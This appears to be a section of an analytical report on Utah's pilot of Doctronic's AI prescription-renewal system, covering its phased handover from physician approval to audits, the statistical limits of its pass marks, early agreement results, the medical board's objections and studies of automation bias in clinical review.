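The radiologists in the MAIRA-X study were grading, whereas a radiologist who signs a report that MAIRA-X drafted would be approving, and one who rechecks some of last month's signed reports would be auditing. A grader can work slowly and blinded, and can disagree with other graders without delaying care, while an approver usually works alone, sees the system's answer first and has patients waiting. Good results in one job don't carry over to another, so a company that reports "physician review" should state which kind it means.

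### How Utah's pilot hands over control

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people in Utah with chronic conditions. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottle, and the system checks a national prescription database. Patients then answer questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

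State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to refill prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), carries signatures from October 2025 and sets out three phases. In the first, physicians grade and approve renewals for 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy. The later phases are audits. In the second, the system sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

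In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review 250 renewals in each class of drug. The signed contract did not set a separate threshold for each class, but the state has since added one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot would previously have advanced to phase two after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medications now advances separately after 250 of its own prescriptions. The state still has to approve each move.

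The change matters because Doctronic started with 191 permitted drugs. A total of 250 reviews would have averaged about 1.3 per drug, and physicians might never have reviewed renewals for some drugs. The contract sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two. A class can still include drugs with very different risks. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, a stronger blood thinner, so 250 good renewals that were nearly all for aspirin would provide little evidence about apixaban renewals.

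### The pass mark, and what 250 reviews can detect

The contract's rules for case review include the rate at which physicians agree with the system but set no minimum. Utah's later pilots do have minimums. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In the first stage of the state's newer pilots that treat conditions such as acne, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. To advance, these pilots need at least 95% agreement and no case in which the system ignored a rule that should have stopped it.

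By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 250 renewals could still have a failure rate of up to 1.2%. If it made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 (0.999 to the power of 250).

Legion's pass mark allows at most 4 disagreements in 250 cases (more than 98% agreement) and at most 9 in 1,000 (more than 99%). The table shows how often a system would pass each stage if cases are independent.

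| True rate of disagreement | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never |
| 4% | 3% | Almost never |

The first stage mainly screens out systems that physicians would overrule at least 3% of the time. The second stage is much stricter, but during it patients get the drugs before a physician reviews the prescription.

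The pass mark also gives every disagreement equal weight, so four unnecessary referrals to a physician count the same as four renewals of a drug that was harming the patient. A rule that allowed several cautious mistakes but no dangerous ones would be safer, and the acne pilots' rule comes closer to that.

Audits in phase three could easily miss an uncommon problem in any one month. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and 5 are unsafe. A 10% sample would include at least one of the 5 only 41% of the time, and a 5% sample only 23% of the time. The physician would then have to recognise that the renewal was unsafe. The odds of catching the problem improve over a year, but each unsafe renewal supplies a patient for up to 90 days, so audits are more useful the sooner they happen.

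It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of them, but the contract requires physicians to review all of them. With 1,000 patients, reviewing every case could rule out a failure rate above 0.3%, while reviewing 10% could rule out only a rate above 3%.

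### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians considered 69% of those referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Overall, physicians agreed with the system about 85% of the time (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

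A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The same counting rule made Flamingo-CXR look better. Here the second review could only raise the figure, because no one reviewed the approved renewals again. The second physician seems to have approved about two-thirds of the questioned renewals (6 of every 9).

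Both 91% and 97% fall short of Legion's 98% mark. That doesn't make the system dangerous, since asking for a blood test is a mild disagreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. As with the automated grader for AMIE, that standard is easy to meet if physicians often disagree with each other.

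Doctronic's own physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about dizziness, or the patient forgot to mention it, the physician would see no problem in the record and approve the drug. High agreement with the AI is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its questioning, which is where a renewal is most likely to go wrong. The state has since started an independent evaluation, but reviewers who only reread the same records would miss the same information. Phoning a random sample of patients would test the questioning directly.

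About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because a physician had to authorise every renewal during those months, the results reflect the system and physician review together, and can't show what would happen once physicians stop approving renewals in advance.

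In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. State officials refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. That argument applies only to phase one, and the board was also worried about the later phases. In June, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice a patient getting worse. The objection is sound because the reviewers could see little beyond the AI's own record.

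The state and the board have since formed a working group. The state has also removed butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) from the list. The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch.

### Do approving clinicians catch errors?

Clinicians who see a system's answer first may accept it without checking it properly, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

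The experiment in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) is closer to the job in Utah. Twenty primary care physicians answered simulated patient messages using prewritten drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors on average and sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. The simulation was small and put no real patients at risk, so physicians may be more careful in practice, but they may also be more rushed.

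Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. At Penda, they often didn't fully follow red alerts that reviewers considered sound. The order of work may explain part of the difference from Utah. Penda's clinicians had already made a decision when the AI flagged it, whereas in Utah the AI's decision comes first and the physician has to find a reason to object.

Physicians' approvals also serve as the test of the system, so over-reliance can make it look safer than it is. A physician who approves an unsafe renewal fails to protect the patient and also records an agreement, which brings the system closer to state permission to work without physicians. Suppose 4% of a system's renewals are unsafe, and physicians never object to a safe one. If they catch every unsafe renewal, the system has a 3% chance of passing Legion's first stage. If they catch only a third, as in the messaging experiment, the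 measured disagreement rate falls to 1.3% and the chance of passing rises to 76%.

Utah could separate the two jobs by having some physicians decide on a renewal before they see the AI's recommendation. It could also plant errors, as Biro and colleagues did. If the state added 50 fictitious unsafe renewals to the queue and physicians stopped only 20, it would know that they were missing more than half of the dangerous cases, which the agreement rate alone would not show. Fifty extra reviews would add little to the cost of a pilot that already requires 250 for each group of drugs.
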